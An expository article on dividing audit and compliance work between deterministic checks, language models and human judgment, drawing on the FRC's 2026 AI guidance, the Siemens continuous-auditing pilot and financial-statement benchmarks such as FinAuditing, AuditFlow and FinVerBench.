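# Deterministic checks and human judgment in AI-assisted auditing and compliance

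## What audits check, and what makes a check deterministic

In an audit, someone independent of an organisation compares the organisation's claims with a standard and reports the result to people who depend on those claims. A compliance review similarly checks an organisation against laws, contracts or internal policies, and the organisation's own staff often carry it out. Both include questions that a fixed rule can settle, such as whether a column of figures adds up, and questions that need judgment, such as whether a company has a serious risk under control. Auditors, lawyers and compliance staff now use AI for both kinds of question, mostly large language models, which generate text piece by piece from patterns learned in training. How far anyone can rely on that help depends on the kind of question.

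### Three settings

In a financial statement audit, an accounting firm examines the accounts that a company's management has prepared and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Shareholders, prospective investors, lenders and other creditors rely on that opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1000*, its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The work consists of many small procedures. Those in *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, range from recalculation, which is checking arithmetic, to analytical procedures, in which the auditor checks whether the figures fit plausible relationships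 in the data.

A SOC 2 report covers a company that runs a service for other businesses, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor. An accountant examines and gives an opinion on the company's controls, which are the rules, processes and technical settings meant to prevent or detect errors and security failures. Customers ask for these reports because a business that hands a task to a supplier stays accountable for it to its own board and regulators, as KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains. According to the audit firm Schellman, a Type I report covers the design of the controls as of a specified date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and it includes the auditor's tests and their results. Only parties who know the system and its risks, such as customers, business partners and regulators, may use the report, according to Blanco-Best's *Comparison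 of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

Document review is part of litigation. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and someone has to go through the emails, contracts and files and mark each one as relevant or not. Lawyers once did all of this by eye, but software now does much of the sorting in a process called technology-assisted review (TAR). The party handing over the documents relies on the review to meet its legal duty. The court and the opposing party also rely on it, though neither normally sees the documents that the reviewers left out.

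### Terms

A *deterministic check* applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer whenever anyone runs it on the same input. A *judgment task* requires competent people to interpret a standard or weigh evidence, and they may reasonably differ. A *reference answer* is the answer people accept as correct and use to score a tool's output. It can come from arithmetic or from a panel of experts, which are not equally reliable.

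*Validation* means showing, with measured results, that a tool or process is accurate enough for a stated use. The use matters because a tool that misses one relevant email in five might be accurate enough for a first look at a case but far too inaccurate to support telling a court that the search is complete. *Assurance* is an independent practitioner's conclusion that raises others' confidence in a claim. A software vendor can validate its own product but cannot provide assurance on it, because the vendor is not independent.

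*Materiality* is the size or nature of an error that could change the decisions of those who rely on a report. In *LLM Output Drift*, a test of language models on financial tasks, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) used a fixed tolerance of 5%, which they took to reflect accounting practice. A percentage is easy to apply, but it measures only the size of an error. A much smaller error can matter because of its nature, for example if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment. A percentage rule also has to be precise about errors exactly at the limit. Their example of a failure, a report of $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million, is off by exactly 5%, but their formula, read as a percentage, counts only differences above 5%.

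### Reproducible is not the same as correct

A check is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same input, whether or not that result is correct. A spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row returns the same wrong total every time. This distinction is easier to miss with language models, because their *temperature* setting can look like a way to make them reliable. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

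Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes its output repeatable in theory, but often not in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The post traces the variation to the way servers group many users' requests into batches. The size of the batch changes with traffic and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the token chosen. When the researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

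The original answers first split after 102 identical tokens, when 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Queens is part of the city, so the variation was not an error. The repaired system would have repeated a wrong birthplace just as consistently.

Most users cannot rewrite a provider's software, so some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models used as graders still changed verdicts at temperature zero, with flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, down from 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature one. The test set was small, and on one question the rate stayed as high as 50%. Lowering the temperature therefore improves consistency without guaranteeing it, but *LLM4Trust* (2026) found no clear correlation between temperature and accuracy across models.

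Khatchadourian and Franco ran each task 16 times at temperature zero. Two small models gave identical text in every run, while a much larger one did so in only two of 16. They sorted the models into tiers on this basis and rated the smallest as suitable for all regulated tasks. The measurements don't justify that rating, because identical wording is no evidence that a figure or a citation is right.

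In a later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) points out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect agreement. In one experiment, models received 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions. They could look up sanctions matches, customer profiles and risk scores before returning one of three labels (escalate, dismiss or investigate). One baseline model had the same label recorded in all eight runs of all 50 cases, and it never looked anything up. Some of those labels may not have been the model's own, since the test software entered "investigate" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output. In a second task, on faulty data records, another model returned "quarantine" in all three runs for a trade with a negative price, but called the tool for escalating the case to a human in only one of them.

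The strength of a consistency claim also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A vendor's report of "fully consistent over three runs" is therefore weak evidence that the model always gives the same answer.

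Averaging many runs or polling several models does not close the gap either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 2,377 student essays. Averaging repeated marks made each model's scores stable but not more accurate. On one exam with a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on the same essays, even though all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks.

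*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a more thorough test, in which a valid grader should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality and change it when a small edit does. Seven models scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts steady but only 0.319 for responding to real changes. The same test suits an audit tool, whose result should stay the same when the columns of an account list are shuffled but change when one account's security setting is switched off.

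### Three questions for any audit task

Repeatability shows little about how far an auditor can rely on a tool's answer. Three other questions cover most of what the auditor needs to know.

*Is the rule fixed?* A practical test is whether two competent people, given the same written instruction, would program the same check.

Without a reference answer to check a tool's output against, people can judge whether the output is persuasive, but they can't measure its error rate.

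*Is the evidence complete and authentic?* Even a carefully written rule cannot answer this question, because it concerns the information that goes into the check. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information that a company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. For electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on, the auditor must test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling. This second requirement comes from amendments on technology-assisted analysis that apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). The PCAOB adopted them to make it less likely that auditors who use such analysis will sign a report without enough evidence. Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must respond when conditions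 suggest that a document is not genuine.

### One control, worked through

Many security reviews include the claim that every administrator account uses multi-factor authentication. Administrator accounts can change a system's settings and other people's access. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from a phone.

The comparison is fully mechanical. The claim is that every administrator account has multi-factor authentication, so a single administrator account without it refutes the claim. A short script can read an exported list of accounts and flag every exception.

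The rule is fixed only once someone has defined its terms, and "administrator" is ambiguous. The AICPA (the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants), which issues the criteria for SOC 2 reports, revised its guidance in 2022. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the revision encourages companies to consider employee, contractor, vendor, business partner, system and service accounts. Programs use service accounts to log in to other programs, and a program can't confirm a login on a phone. An engineer may also lack the administrator role but have permission to grant it to herself. "Uses" is ambiguous too, because an account may be enrolled in multi-factor authentication while the system still accepts a password alone. Each set of definitions gives a deterministic check, but the checks can return different answers about the same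 company on the same day.

Some parts of the claim have reference answers. Anyone can rerun the comparison. To establish who counts as an administrator, two experienced engineers could label a sample of accounts using a written definition and settle their disagreements. An AI tool's error rate could then be measured against their labels. It is harder to establish whether the control is *sufficient*. Criterion CC6.1 in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) calls for access security "to meet the entity's objectives", and CC6.6 calls for protection against outside threats. Neither names multi-factor authentication. According to the compliance software vendor Drata, the 2022 guidance mentions it as an example, and a company need not meet every point in that guidance. The AICPA states that applying the criteria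 "requires judgment". One auditor might accept codes sent by text message, while another might reject them because attackers can intercept them. A panel could vote on whether to accept them, but the result would be a record of opinion more than a correct answer.

The script tests the exported list, which may not match *A*. If the company uses two cloud providers and the export covers only one, the other provider's administrators are not checked. An empty list passes because it contains no row that fails. An altered export or a fabricated screenshot also passes. An auditor can reduce these risks by running the export herself and comparing it with staff records and the list of systems in use. The state of the accounts on one date may be enough for a Type I report, but for a Type II report covering a year, the auditor needs a log of changes or a series of earlier exports, because an export from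 the last day leaves the other months untested.

### Why two categories are too few

The three questions do not follow the common division of this work, which gives deterministic checks to machines and judgment tasks to people.

| Task | Is the rule fixed? | Is there a reference answer? | What the evidence must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate an invoice total | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic | The invoice is genuine |
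| Compare administrator accounts with security settings | Yes, once the terms are defined | Yes, by rerunning the comparison | The list is complete, unaltered and covers the right dates |
| Confirm that a manager signed off a review | Yes | Yes, by looking at the record | The signature is genuine and a real review lies behind it |
| Decide whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit | No | Yes, from lawyers' labels on a sample | The collection includes every source |
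| Decide whether access controls are sufficient | No | At best, a panel's opinion | The description matches the systems and threats that exist |

Lawyers disagree about which documents are relevant to a lawsuit, but they can still label a random sample and use it to estimate recall (the share of relevant documents found) and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant). Human marks can be used in a similar way to check models that mark essays. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the spread among models was 15% to 33%. He used the human marks to measure these differences and largely correct them. Adjusting each model against 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly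 failed fell from 56% to 10%. Disagreement over individual essays remained, and an adjustment can become outdated when the model version changes, which shifted marks by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. These error rates will not carry over to audit files, but the procedure could work wherever auditors have scored enough examples by hand.

The sign-off in the table is the opposite case. Many companies rely on a manager to review a set of figures and investigate large differences, and a script can instantly confirm that every review is signed. But the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, says the signature alone provides "little or no evidence" that the control works. The auditor has to examine how the manager identified significant differences, how the manager investigated them and whether the conclusions hold up. Running the script on all reviews instead of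 a sample would give a more complete count of signatures, but the auditor would still have to do this work.

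## How audit procedures are divided between rules, AI and people

Well before language models existed, auditors began separating the steps that a program can run from those that a person must judge. They did this through *continuous auditing*, in which software tests transactions and controls as events happen, or soon afterwards, and raises an alarm when something departs from what the auditor expects. AT&T had a working version for its billing data by 1991, but the accounting profession was slow to adopt the idea, partly because a program cannot take over a step that exists only as an experienced auditor's habit. Much audit practice was idiosyncratic, as Alles, Tostes and colleagues observed in *Continuous auditing* (2006), and nobody had yet analysed it as a process.

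### The Siemens pilot

In the mid-2000s, Siemens, the German engineering group, ran its business on SAP, a software package that combines functions such as purchasing, sales and accounting. Its US internal audit staff needed almost 70 person-days to audit each site's SAP system, according to *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that surveys the field. At that pace they could audit each site only once every two years, too seldom to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened the rules on companies' financial controls.

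In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe a pilot system they built with Siemens' IT audit department. It ran separately on top of Siemens' own software and could read the data there but not change it. The team followed the existing audit programme closely to save money and time, but still had to redesign some of it to separate the parts they could formalise, or turn into exact rules, from the parts they could not. They concluded that people "grossly underestimated" how much of audit procedure, and even of audit judgment, can be formalised.

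Suppose, for example, that the audit programme tells the auditor to review whether password settings are adequate. A program can check that every system requires at least 12 characters, but a person still has to decide whether 12 is enough and what to do about an old system that allows only eight. Someone makes these judgments once, when writing the rule, instead of at every site. All sites then get the same treatment, but a badly chosen rule fails at all of them. Walker quotes a related warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that constant monitoring of weak controls can create a false sense of security.

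The share of the audit that Siemens automated is less certain than later accounts suggest. According to Walker, who cites later research rather than the paper on the pilot, the auditors first estimated that they could automate 25% of their audit actions, then found that they could automate 68% after redesigning manual steps. A page later, Walker treats the 68% as the share Siemens had automated, rather than the share it could automate, and uses it to calculate first-year savings of $53 million. The figures Walker cites from the pilot paper count controls instead of actions. Half the controls needed little or no change to work with the new system, and redesign could bring in about another quarter. None of these figures measures how often the automated checks were right, and counting steps gives a trivial setting the same weight as a difficult question about fraud.

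Siemens expected some of the remaining 32% to become unnecessary because automated checks collect evidence more often and more consistently. That is plausible for manual steps that auditors did only to make up for scarce data, but less so for steps in which they judge whether a control makes sense.

Frequent checks can produce so many false alarms that the people who receive them stop looking. Suppose a program tests 500 settings and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of them. It produces five false alarms per audit if it runs once every two years, but more than 1,800 a year if it runs daily. Alles and colleagues considered preventing such "alarm floods" critical to their project. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to a person according to that person's role. The automation therefore created a new judgment task, deciding which alarms each person should review.

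### Exceptions and anomalies

Kogan and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Siemens pilot, later designed a two-layer auditing system. They described it in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (2014) and simulated its use on purchasing data from a large health care provider. The first layer tests records against the deterministic rules of the business process. The second uses statistical models of how the process normally behaves, such as how deliveries follow orders, and flags departures. They called a broken rule an *exception* and an unusual pattern an *anomaly*.

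Rule checks and statistical models can both be deterministic, since a fitted model with a fixed cut-off flags the same records every time. But their flags mean different things. A payment flagged for lacking a required purchase order has broken a rule. If a model flags an unusual gap between orders and deliveries, the cause might be fraud, a strike or a public holiday, and someone has to find out which.

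The simulation also included auditors investigating anomalies daily and correcting the errors they found. Kogan and colleagues concluded that continuous auditing of complete data can give better results, but only if auditors adapt their practices. The evidence comes from one company's data and a simulated audit, so it is better evidence for the design than for the results an audit team would get from it.

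### The UK guidance on language models

Language models fit neither layer. They can interpret a contract clause, which a fixed rule cannot, but their errors are harder to predict than a rule's. On 30 March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on how to build them into audits. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The FRC wrote it to set down good practice, not in response to poor audits. The human auditor remains accountable for the result.

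The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that develop tools in audit firms. As well as generative AI, it covers *agentic* systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some freedom to decide how. The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories.

The first risk is that the output is deficient. The model may invent, omit or distort something, or the person using it may give it inadequate instructions. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor tells a tool to compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and then combine the results, but doesn't tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall verdict may therefore be too favourable even if every comparison is right.

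An auditor can also misuse a sound output. If a tool finds and summarises the lease clauses in a set of contracts, the auditor may mistake the result for a summary of the full contracts and never look for other obligations. The third risk is that the firm's methodology fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and staff follow instructions. For example, a tool may examine every item in a population but provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor's own test would. A firm that treats the two kinds of evidence as equally strong overstates what it knows. A better model would reduce the risk of faulty output but do little about the other two risks.

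The FRC lists four kinds of mitigation against deficient output: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review or oversight. Certification means the firm tests and approves a tool for a particular use. The FRC notes that testing a commercial model's output may be more important than it is for other software, because audit firms usually can't inspect the data behind the model. Firms can also rely more on one mitigation and less on another. For example, a tool that performs well in tests may need less review. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing gives less assurance about the answers they will get, so they may need to do more review.

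The FRC leaves this balance to professional judgment and sets no maximum error rate. It accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole would still reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. That is reasonable in principle, but a firm can only make the comparison if it has some estimate of both risks.

Deterministic checks can be built into the system's design. The FRC recommends *rules-based protocols*, which are fixed criteria for how the parts of a system behave. With an output schema, for example, a program can reject an answer that cites no source, falls outside a plausible range or contains figures that do not add up. Other protocols limit which tools the system may use and define when it must ask a person for permission or help. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who belonged to a working group that contributed to the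 guidance, gives similar advice in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). He recommends using a rules-based tool alongside the AI to analyse data.

Such rules are better at checking form than substance. A program can confirm that a quoted clause appears word for word in the contract, but not that the clause supports the model's conclusion. It also can't detect from the answer alone that the model overlooked another clause. The FRC suggests that a second model could review the first one's work, but that review would also be a model's judgment.

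### Contract review, step by step

Auditors often test a sample of a company's contracts to see whether it has recorded revenue correctly. In one of its two worked examples, the FRC imagines a firm with a tool that goes through the contracts and selects the riskier ones for this sample.

A program divides each contract into passages and gives each passage a stable identifier so that the tool can cite it later. A language model then follows a prewritten prompt to extract the passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as a bonus, a refund, a contingent payment or a contract length above a set limit, are unambiguous once the model has found the text. For these, the model labels the passage and the system records the indicator as present.

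Even here, the model does more than search for words. A keyword search for "refund" gives the same result every time, but it misses clauses that promise to return the customer's money without using that word, and it flags clauses that rule refunds out. The FRC's firm tells the model that terminology differs between contracts and includes such differences in its tests.

Other indicators need evaluation. The FRC names three, all from the accounting rules on revenue. The first is whether the goods and services in the contract are *distinct*, so that the company must account for them separately, as it might for a machine and a maintenance plan. The second is whether control passes to the customer over time or at a single moment, which affects when the company records the revenue. The third concerns payments that depend on future events, such as a performance bonus. The company may count only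 the amount that it is unlikely to have to reverse later. For each indicator, a separate prompt gives the model the relevant passages and the criteria for judging them, and the model can look up reference material selected by the firm.

If the model has low confidence about whether to extract a passage or how to evaluate it, it escalates the passage to the auditor. A calculator then combines all the indicators into a risk score, using weights that the firm sets after consulting its audit and accounting specialists. Contracts that score above a threshold form the sample. The auditor tests these contracts and can see which indicators each one triggered.

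The FRC gives no weights or threshold, so the table uses invented ones to show the calculation for a single contract. In this example, any contract scoring above 5 enters the sample.

| Indicator | How the tool settles it | Invented weight | Points for this contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, bonus or contingent payment | Extraction | 2 | 2 |
| Contract longer than three years | Extraction | 1 | 1 |
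| Doubt about whether goods and services are distinct | Extraction and evaluation | 3 | 3 |
| Doubt about when control passes to the customer | Extraction and evaluation | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 |

### How extraction errors reach the score

The contract scores 6 and enters the sample. If the model overlooks any of the three indicators present, the score falls to 5 or less and the contract drops out. The calculator adds its inputs correctly in both cases, so rerunning it with the same inputs won't correct a wrong score.

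Suppose the model finds each of the three indicators 95% of the time and its misses are independent. It would then find all three about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the tool would leave out about 14 of every 100 contracts like this one. If the model also evaluates the third indicator correctly only 90% of the time, the share of contracts with a correct score falls to about 77%.

The 86% figure assumes that misses are independent, but they may cluster in the same badly scanned contracts. The model would then find all three indicators more often, though never more than 95% of the time. If the misses never coincided, the figure would be 85%, the lowest possible, so 86% is close to the worst case for a model with this accuracy.

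The firm can compensate by lowering the threshold. If every contract above 3 enters the sample, the tool needs to find only the third indicator and either of the other two. With perfect evaluation, it selects this contract about 95% of the time. The auditor then also has to test the contracts that actually score 4 or 5. The FRC recognises this trade-off and expects the firm to consider the tool's measured performance when setting the threshold.

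Escalation helps less with this kind of error. A model can refer an ambiguous clause to the auditor, and the FRC's firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous cases, but a model can't refer a clause it has overlooked. A fixed rule could catch some of these errors, for example by sending every contract within one point of the threshold to a person. In the example, a person would see the contract if the model missed only its length (a score of 5) or only the refund term (a score of 4), but not if it missed the three-point indicator (a score of 3).

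Auditors are also more likely to notice one type of error than the other. If the tool wrongly selects a contract, the auditor tests it and can see that the risk is absent, but probably nobody reads a contract that the tool wrongly leaves out. In the FRC's example, the auditor checks that the selection as a whole fits what the team knows about the company and stays alert for signs of trouble while testing the selected contracts, but nobody reviews the classification contract by contract. The firm therefore relies on its earlier tests of the tool, and the FRC calls performance in those tests a good proxy for performance in use. That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones tested. Checking a random sample of the contracts left out would give direct evidence of the tool's performance on each audit, but the FRC's example does not include this step.

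### Why the auditor still reads the minutes

The FRC's other example demands more of the human reviewer, although it looks simpler. Auditors often read the minutes of a company's board meetings for signs of risk, such as a dispute with a large customer. The tool divides the minutes into passages with identifiers and summarises each meeting. It then searches all the meetings for themes that no single set of minutes reveals, and combines the results. The model is prompted to cite a passage for everything it includes and to include a matter when in doubt. The auditor must still read the minutes and check that the summary is complete and accurate.

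In the FRC's example, an imaginary firm chose a simple tool with a full human review over a more complex system that might have made a full reading unnecessary. The firm was very uncertain whether current models could perform consistently enough for the complex system, and it judged the simple tool with full review the more efficient way to reach enough confidence. Because a person reads everything, the firm can approve the tool with a higher error rate than it would otherwise accept.

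The tasks differ in other ways that support the same choice. The contract tool looks for indicators that specialists listed in advance, so the firm can test how often it finds each one. Nobody can list everything that might matter in a year of board meetings, and someone reading only the summary can't tell what it omits. The amount of reading also differs, since one person can read a year's minutes but a large company may have thousands of contracts.

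The value of an AI tool also depends on what auditors would do without it. Without the contract tool, they would still test only a sample and leave most contracts unread, so the tool has to choose a better sample than another method would. Without the summary tool, they would read the minutes. A summary that replaced this reading could lose information that auditors now get, but one used alongside it can draw attention to something they would have missed. That benefit shrinks if automation bias leads auditors to skim whatever the summary leaves out.

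Each example is a coherent design in which every step has an owner, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the amount of human review depends on what the earlier steps can establish. But the firm is hypothetical, and the FRC reports no measured error rates for either tool. A design document can show that someone has considered each way a tool might fail, but test results are needed to show how often it does.

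The design also assumes a firm with its own technology and methodology specialists. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at ICAEW, points out that smaller firms don't have such teams and depend on outside providers. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology faculty board, adds that most AI tools in auditing today are features of existing products. He would have liked advice on what to ask the vendors. A firm that buys the contract tool as part of an existing product may be unable to see the weights, let alone test each prompt.

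### What the guidance assumes about models

The FRC's advice to use a calculator is sound because an auditor can inspect the formula and rerun it. The FRC bases this and some of its other advice on claims about what language models cannot do. It says they reproduce statistical patterns "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic", and that this is why they are often weak at calculation. That claim is now a poor guide to performance. By late 2026 the strongest models solve research problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An audit firm does not need to settle whether they truly understand any of it.

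The FRC also recommends splitting a task into smaller prompts, partly because a model can apply only a limited amount of computation to each one. This limit matters less for models that can reason at length before answering. With smaller prompts, the firm can still test extraction and evaluation separately and find out which one fails.

Other limits concern information, and greater ability does not remove them. A model can take in only a finite amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. A larger window can fit a longer contract, but the model may still overlook a clause in the middle. No model can consider a side agreement that the client never handed over. A firm also has to test a model on scanned contracts to learn how often it misses refund terms in them, because this can't be inferred from its success in mathematics.

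The requirement to read all the minutes depends most directly on what AI models can do, since the FRC's firm based it partly on doubts about the models of early 2026. A firm with a newer model could test whether those doubts still apply. It could take the minutes from a few hundred past audits, have experienced auditors list the matters that bear on risk without seeing the tool's summaries, and count how many of those matters the summaries omit. The auditors would sometimes disagree about what to list, so the firm would need at least two for each set of minutes. It would also have to decide which omissions are serious, because omitting one lawsuit may be worse than omitting ten routine approvals.

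## Benchmarks of AI on financial statements

A firm that lacks error rates for an AI tool can start from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with reference answers that researchers use to score many models in the same way. The score is usually the share of a model's answers that match the reference answers. Most audit benchmarks begin with real company filings. Some researchers plant errors in them, for example by raising one figure by 5%. They then know where each error is, but real companies may make different errors. Other researchers collect errors that someone has found in real filings. These errors are realistic, but the set leaves out any kind of error that nobody was looking for.

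A benchmark also needs filings without errors. If every filing in the set contains an error, a program that flags every filing gets a perfect score, and the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Several of the best-known audit benchmarks include no error-free filings.

### Checking a total in a tagged filing

Companies listed in the United States file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format in which a machine-readable tag links each number to an accounting concept, a period and a unit. Most of the concepts come from a *taxonomy*, an official dictionary of US accounting terms. An XBRL filing consists of six linked documents. One holds the reported values and one defines the data types. The other four record which items add up to which totals, how the items appear on the page, how they relate in meaning, and what their readable names are.

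Because the filing lists the components of each total, a program can recompute the total. In an example from *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a company reports total assets of 100 but lists current assets of 60 and noncurrent assets of 45, which add up to 105. The gap of 5 is larger than the rule allows, so the filing fails the check.

The rule has to allow some gap because companies round their figures. Suppose the figures are in millions and the exact components are 60.4 and 45.4. They appear as 60 and 45, which add up to 105, but their exact total of 105.8 appears as 106. Rounding alone can therefore explain a gap of 1 but not a gap of 5. *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks figures in AI-written answers against filings, allows a gap of only half a unit in the last reported place, so it would reject the correctly rounded total of 106.

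The check also cannot show which number is wrong. The total may be too low, or the company may have overstated one of the components. These benchmarks assume the components are correct and use 105 as the reference answer. That is good enough for scoring, but an auditor would have to check the company's records.

### FinAuditing

The Data Quality Committee, an industry body, publishes automated rules for XBRL filings, including the one in this example. In *FINAUDITING*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 error messages that these rules produced for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. They kept the nine most common error types and built 1,102 test cases from 218 filings, with an average length of about 34,000 tokens per case. They tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 12 open models, the newest from mid-2025.

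| Task | Cases | What the model must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 330 | List the tags that are wrong for their context | 12.4% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Relationship extraction | 440 | Choose which of three errors affects two given concepts | 91.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 332 | Give the reported value and the recomputed value | 13.9% (Fin-o1-14B) |

The semantic matching score is the share of cases in which the model's first 20 answers included at least one wrong tag. For relationship extraction, the prompt names both concepts, defines the three possible errors and tells the model that one of them applies. The model doesn't have to search for the problem, which probably explains much of the difference between this score and the other two.

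The 13.9% is partly a result of the test's settings. Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens and required a strict format. Fin-o1-14B, the best model on the mathematical task, broke the format in 71% of cases but was right in nearly half of the rest. Fin-o1-14B and Qwen3-32B both scored zero on the other two tasks. Both models can reason at length before answering, so they may have run out of tokens first.

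### AuditFlow and the source of its gain

Yan Wang, who led the work on FinAuditing, also led AuditFlow, a system that leaves calculation to deterministic tools and uses language models to direct the search. Two "junior" agents investigate each case, one starting from the accounting rules and the other from the reported figures. They call tools that fetch values, trace relationships and run three checks: whether a value is negative where a rule forbids it, whether breakdowns agree with their totals, and whether components add up. An agent normally can't finish until it has run all three. If the two disagree on the verdict or on which rule was broken, a "senior" agent directs further investigation for up to three rounds. A formula then combines their reports.

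Wang and colleagues tested AuditFlow on 1,000 recorded violations from 548 filings dated 2021 to 2026. An answer counted as correct only if both the reported value and the recomputed value were right. AuditFlow scored 87.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while a single agent with the same model and tools scored 68.6%.

The deterministic checkers scored 86.7% without a language model, so the team of agents added less than it appears to in that comparison. Adding Sonnet and the three-agent procedure corrected 11 wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong, a net gain of one percentage point. Of the five other models tested in AuditFlow, one beat the checkers by 0.3 points, one tied with them and three did worse.

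The checkers therefore account for most of the score. Removing them in a test on 300 cases lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. But a model with access to checkers may not use them well. The single agent could call every checker, yet it scored 18 points lower than the checkers alone and gave no usable answer in 19% of cases.

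The strength of AuditFlow's checkers is less surprising because software using fixed rules had found all 1,000 violations, and the checkers apply versions of the same rules. The benchmark can show whether a model can repeat the software's work, but not whether it would find errors that the software misses.

One experiment gave AuditFlow a less complete version of the check for negative values and varied whether the agents could report violations that the checkers had missed. Allowing these reports raised Sonnet's accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, from 68.3% to 59.7%. With the fuller checker, Sonnet gained only two points. A good model's judgment is thus most useful where the rules have gaps. However, the real benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the test included no correct filings that an agent could wrongly flag.

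### Newer scores on the same kind of check

The 13.9% from 2025 no longer reflects what models can do. AuditFlow also tested coding agents, AI systems that can write and run programs, on 100 cases chosen for difficulty. Without AuditFlow's tools, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 83 and GPT-6 Astra solved 85. With the tools, they solved 91 and 93. GPT-6 Astra with the tools solved every case except the seven that involved breakdowns, which no agent solved. The cases and scoring differ from those in FinAuditing, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but those differences alone can't explain a jump from 14% to 85%.

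The software around a model also affects its score. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in five agent frameworks, the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its actions. On 67 XBRL cases, the best of the 30 combinations scored 54.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored from 16% to 47%, depending only on the framework. A low score in one framework is therefore weak evidence that the model itself is limited.

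### False alarms on correct statements

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured how often a model would report an error in a correct filing, which none of the scores so far do. It took simplified financial statements from 43 large US companies and changed one figure at a time, by between 0.5% and more than 20%. The main comparison used 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with a planted error. Each model received a checklist of relationships to test and had to decide whether the statements contained an error.

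Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as erroneous. Seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set they were given. They therefore caught all 62 errors but were right 59% of the time, the same score as a program that always answers "error". That program would score 97.8% on Panda's full collection, where nearly all the statements contain errors.

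Most of the false alarms that Panda examined did not come from bad arithmetic. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement left out Cisco's other current assets, which made up the difference. The checklist encouraged this mistake by listing simplified sums as relationships to check. A better prompt might therefore reduce the false alarms considerably. Panda does not present the results as a general ranking of models.

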